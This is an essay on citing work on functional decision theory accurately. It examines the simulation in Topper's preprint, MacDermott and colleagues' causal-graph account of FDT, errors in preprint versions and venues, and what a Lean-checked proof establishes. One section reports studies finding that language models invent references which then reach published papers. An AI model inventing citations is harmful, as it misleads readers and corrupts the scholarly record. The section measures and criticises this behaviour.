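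Topper writes in the abstract that it "has been shown in previous research" how FDT can outperform CDT and EDT, so the topic page credits Topper with something that Topper credits to others. The abstract doesn't name the earlier research. The obvious candidates are the 2017 preprint, which describes its own case for FDT as informal, and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which was published in a journal in the same month as the first version of Topper's paper. Neither the preprint nor the drafts of the article contain a theorem that followers of FDT do better. If these are the works Topper had in mind, "an informal case" became "has been shown" in 2020 and "demonstrate" in 2026, although nobody had proved the claim in between.

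Topper's sentence is defensible if one reads "can" strictly, since a single problem in which FDT does better is enough. For the comparison with CDT, Newcomb's problem is an example if one measures success by what followers of each theory receive. But CDT can also outperform FDT. In the game with two buttons, Fiona presses the same one as her copy and gets nothing, while a follower of CDT can press the other and collect $100. Since each theory can outperform the other, Topper's sentence doesn't establish which is better, but readers who see the word "demonstrate" will probably think it does.

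### Topper's simulation

Topper's paper has no numbered theorem. It compares the three theories, applies FDT to some classical problems in game theory, and argues for extending FDT to human problems. It then simulates an evolutionary environment in which agents who follow different theories compete directly. The abstract refers to "other theories", but the simulation includes only followers of FDT and CDT, so the topic page cannot use it to support a claim about EDT.

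A simulation also tests the rules someone programmed, which may differ from the theories they are named after. The equation in the 2017 preprint needs a graph of what depends on the agent's decision, and the preprint uses graphs drawn by hand. Anyone who simulates FDT therefore has to decide, before running the program, how FDT agents will recognise each kind of opponent and what they will do against it, and those choices can determine the result.

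Suppose a programmer pairs agents at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and lets the types that earn more become more common. The payoffs are the ones used for FairBot, with 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector against −1 for the cooperator. The programmer codes CDT as "always defect" and FDT as "cooperate with followers of FDT and defect against everyone else". If FDT agents make up a share x of the population and never mistake an opponent's type, they earn 2x on average and CDT agents earn 0. It follows from these payoffs, without running a simulation, that FDT spreads from any starting share above zero. CliqueBots, which cooperate only with agents that run the same code, would spread among DefectBots in the same way, even though they follow no decision theory.

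If the FDT agents cannot tell types apart and cooperate with everyone, they earn 3x − 1 and CDT agents earn 3x, so FDT always dies out. Between these extremes, suppose each FDT agent identifies its opponent's type correctly with probability r. The averages are then:

- FDT agents: 2rx − (1 − r)(1 − x)
- CDT agents: 3(1 − r)x

FDT agents earn more only if r is above one half and x is greater than (1 − r)/(4r − 2).

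| Chance of identifying an opponent correctly | Share of FDT agents needed for FDT to spread |
|---|---|
| 100% | Any share above zero |
| 90% | More than 6.25% |
| 80% | More than about 17% |
| 70% | More than 37.5% |
| 60% or less | FDT never spreads |

The same programmer could make FDT win or go extinct by changing one number. Neither result would be much evidence for or against the theory, because a real follower of FDT would account for the error rate and sometimes defect against everyone.

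The example also shows that evolutionary success is a different measure from utility, since a theory can give its followers the best advice available to them and still be displaced by free riders. With r at 90% and x at 6%, FDT agents average 0.014 if they cooperate with those they recognise and 0 if they all defect, so by their own standard they should cooperate. But CDT agents benefit from the FDT agents' mistakes and average 0.018, so CDT spreads.

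Topper has published the code, so anyone who wants to cite the simulation can check how it represents each theory. The relevant details are what an agent knows about its opponent, whether CDT agents get the same information and can act on it, the payoffs, the starting shares, and the rule by which the population changes. If FDT agents recognise each other perfectly and CDT agents have no use for the information, most of the result comes from how the agents were coded. A simulation in which agents sometimes make mistakes, run with several starting shares, would be more informative, but we would still learn only about the rule that the programmer wrote for FDT.

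### FDT as a change to a decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues offer a way of drawing decision problems that shows where EDT, CDT and FDT differ. They prove no theorem and run no simulation, but their paper has three numbered definitions and three numbered examples, which someone skimming could mistake for theorems.

They start from Pearl's causal graphs. In Newcomb's problem, let D be the agent's decision, P the prediction and U the utility, which depends on both. To each of these variables they add a second one, written with a tilde, for the mechanism that sets its probabilities given whatever feeds into it. The mechanism behind the decision, D̃, is the agent's decision rule. The predictor bases her forecast on that rule, so an arrow runs from D̃ to the mechanism behind P. They call the result a mechanised causal graph. Their formulas for EDT and CDT match those in the 2017 preprint,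 apart from the notation. Under FDT, an agent maximises:

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

A follower of EDT treats her decision as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence about her rule, which is evidence about the prediction, so she takes one box. A follower of CDT sets her decision from outside, which cuts the arrow from her rule (D̃) to her decision (D). Her choice then gives her no evidence about the prediction, so she takes both boxes. A follower of FDT sets the rule itself, which affects both the decision and the prediction, so she takes one box.

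In this scheme, FDT differs from CDT in two ways, which the graphs show separately. The agent chooses a rule and ignores what she has observed, which MacDermott and colleagues call being updateless, and she uses a logical notion of cause instead of a physical one. Combining the options gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
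| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT that updates | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT already takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, so those problems give no reason to adopt a logical notion of cause. Only the twin prisoner's dilemma separates updateless CDT from FDT. In a physical graph, both twins' rules come from the same source code, and changing what one copy compiles into doesn't affect the other. In a logical graph, changing the agent's rule means changing how that code compiles everywhere, so an arrow runs from her rule to her twin's. FDT cooperates because of that arrow, which the person drawing the graph has to choose to include.

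MacDermott and colleagues explain how, in principle, an agent could learn what she needs to know to follow EDT, CDT or updateless CDT. For EDT, she can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they choose and what they get. For CDT, she needs a randomised trial that assigns actions to such agents, run by an outsider whose assignments the predictor cannot foresee. For updateless CDT, the trial would assign whole decision rules. For FDT, she would need to know what would happen if every existing copy of some source code compiled differently, and no known experiment reveals that. Giving a new rule to one twin does not help, because the other still runs the old code. They conclude that for FDT "something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed", and they do not supply one. The version of FDT that updates has the same problem.

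The table also contradicts the topic page's use of the paper. FDT and updateless EDT make the same choice in all three problems, so FDT does not outperform updateless EDT there. MacDermott and colleagues call updateless EDT "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", since it needs no theory of logical causes and seems to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Someone could fairly cite this paper as a reason to do without FDT.

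Its one comparison of winnings gives the same totals as the 2017 preprint does for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Those totals favour FDT only if one measures success before anyone sees the boxes, and updateless EDT and updateless CDT earn exactly as much as FDT.

Two further conditions would be easy to omit. The predictor in this version forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If she instead forecast only whether the agent would take one box, an agent could resolve to take one box only when the million was missing, and would falsify every forecast. MacDermott and colleagues rule this out by making predictions depend on the agent's rule and never on the decision itself, whereas Meacham does so by forbidding such policies. A result about "transparent Newcomb" therefore needs a note on which version it concerns.

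MacDermott and colleagues also define FDT slightly differently from the 2017 preprint. In the preprint's equation, the agent chooses an output for the observation she has made. MacDermott and colleagues instead have her choose the whole rule that maps observations to outputs, "for simplicity", according to a footnote. UDT 1.1 differs from UDT 1.0 in the same way, and in Dai's game with two numbered copies, that change raises the payoff from nothing to $10 each. If somebody proved a theorem about one version of FDT, it would not automatically hold for the other.

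### Versions, venues and slips

arXiv's record for Topper gives two versions, dated 6 May 2020 and 26 April 2021, and no journal reference. MacDermott and colleagues submitted theirs on 20 July 2023. No refereed version of either paper seems to exist, so the accurate description of both is "preprint". A blank journal field on arXiv is not conclusive, because authors fill it in themselves and often forget. The journal's own site, the conference's list of accepted papers and the authors' publication lists are better places to look. Searching by title alone can fail as well, as it would with Critch's theorem, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published under a new name.

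The venue printed on a PDF may be out of date. Someone who copied the header of MIRI's workshop draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* would cite a refereed journal article as a workshop paper. Copying from another paper's bibliography can also introduce errors. MacDermott and colleagues list the article with the right journal and pages but date it to January 2020, although the issue is from May. They date the FDT preprint to May 2018, which is correct for its second version but could lead a reader to think the preprint first appeared after the 2017 paper.

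Checking for errata includes looking for mistakes that nobody has reported. MacDermott and colleagues write at one point that a causal decision theorist should "one-box" in the transparent problem. But their table has her taking both boxes, and the reason they give, that her choice cannot affect the contents, also supports two-boxing. Someone searching the PDF for a quotation could conclude the opposite of what they mean. A footnote also calculates a CDT follower's expected winnings as 99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000, which is $10,990. The printed total of $11,000 is correct, because a lucky two-boxer gets $1,001,000, not $1,000,000. Neither slip affects their argument.

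### References that do not exist

Increasingly, a reader also has to check that the cited work exists, because language models sometimes invent references. In 2026, several groups measured how many invented references had reached the published literature.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper, including workshop papers, from three language-processing conference series in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist. Half of these were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference examined, and more than 100 of that half had been accepted for the main conference or its companion volume.

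GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Its software flagged citations that it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and its staff checked each by hand. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 citations that the staff judged to be invented, which came from 53 papers, or about 1.1% of those scanned. Between three and five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but its figure could also be too low, because nobody checked by hand the references that its software passed.

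The rates in biomedicine are lower but rising fast. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. One paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. The same survey reports that Zhao and colleagues estimated around 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone across four collections of papers. Their figure is much larger partly because they estimated a total, while Topaz and colleagues counted the cases they identified. Differences in method also make it unsafe to infer that computer scientists invent more references than doctors do.

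Invented references can be hard to spot. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers research on computing education, gives an example with a real title and the right venue but a list of prominent authors who had nothing to do with the paper. Its checkers began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 were invented. These were spread over 14 papers, one of which had seven. The SIGCSE technical symposium was the field's largest source of cases, rising from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. The checkers used a deliberately strict test, so some of the other 434 references may also be invented, but a reference may equally fail to match a database because a person copied it carelessly.

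All these studies count references to works that do not exist or references with made-up details. They don't measure how often writers cite a real work for something it does not establish, which is the more common danger in this literature. The topic page's references to Topper and to MacDermott and colleagues would pass all of these tests. People made this kind of error long before language models did, and a model that summarises human writing can repeat it without inventing anything. Software can confirm that a paper exists, but somebody still has to read it to check that it establishes the cited result.

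### What a machine-checked proof settles

When a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. This is stronger assurance than a referee can give by working through the key steps. A gap like the one Open Philanthropy's reviewer found in a lemma would have stopped the proof from compiling. Formal statements also preserve the order of "every" and "some", which is easy to lose in prose.

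The reader still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim made in prose. For example, a Lean file could contain a theorem called "FDT is optimal" that represents a decision problem as a list of policies, each with a number for its payoff. The file defines FDT as the function that picks a policy with the highest number, then proves that no policy on the list has a higher number than the one FDT picks. Lean would accept this proof, which is only a few lines long, and would also accept it with "FDT" replaced by "CDT" throughout. But the file contains no predictor, no graph and no account of what would happen if an algorithm returned a different output. The theories disagree about what payoff to assign each policy, and whoever wrote the file settled that question by choosing the numbers. A causal decision theorist would have chosen different ones.

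A few checks expose most problems of this kind. The first is to have Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on, because Lean lets an author leave a placeholder where a proof should be, and the list will include any placeholder. The second is to read each definition in the theorem, down to the level of numbers and functions, ignoring the names. The third is to try the definitions on familiar cases. A formal definition of fairness should admit Newcomb's problem and exclude the predictor who rewards alphabetical choices. If it also admits Fiona's game with the two buttons, a theorem that FDT always wins in fair problems must be using some other definition of FDT. The last is to check that something satisfies the hypotheses. A theorem about all problems with two incompatible properties is true because no such problems exist, and Lean will certify it.

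### How to word the citation

An accurate citation names the kind of support in its verb. Authors *prove* theorems, *define* terms, *simulate* populations and *argue* for philosophical positions, and "show" and "demonstrate" blur all four. It also gives the venue and any hypothesis without which the claim would be false. The sentence on the topic page could become:

In a preprint, Topper argues that FDT does well in several classical games, and simulates FDT agents competing with CDT agents. In another preprint, MacDermott and colleagues define FDT with causal graphs and say that applying it would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

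This is longer and less impressive than the original, and a reader can check every part of it.

For a theorem that exists only on a forum, the hypotheses matter most, because no referee has insisted on them. The date matters too, since authors can edit their posts:

In a January 2015 forum post, Fallenstein proved that modal UDT gets the best available outcome in any provably extensional problem with finitely many actions and outcomes, if it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus a suitable true axiom. The axiom may differ from problem to problem. No refereed version seems to exist.

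For a preprint that argues informally, the version should be clear and the verb modest:

In a 2017 preprint (second version, 2018), Yudkowsky and Soares argue informally that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT and EDT on several well-known problems. They say they do not know whether FDT is optimal.

For a philosophical argument that has passed review, the journal's name belongs in the sentence, but it does not turn "argue" into "prove":

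Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* is a refereed article published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. It uses examples to argue that CDT and EDT each give wrong advice in some problems, and that FDT avoids both sets of mistakes.
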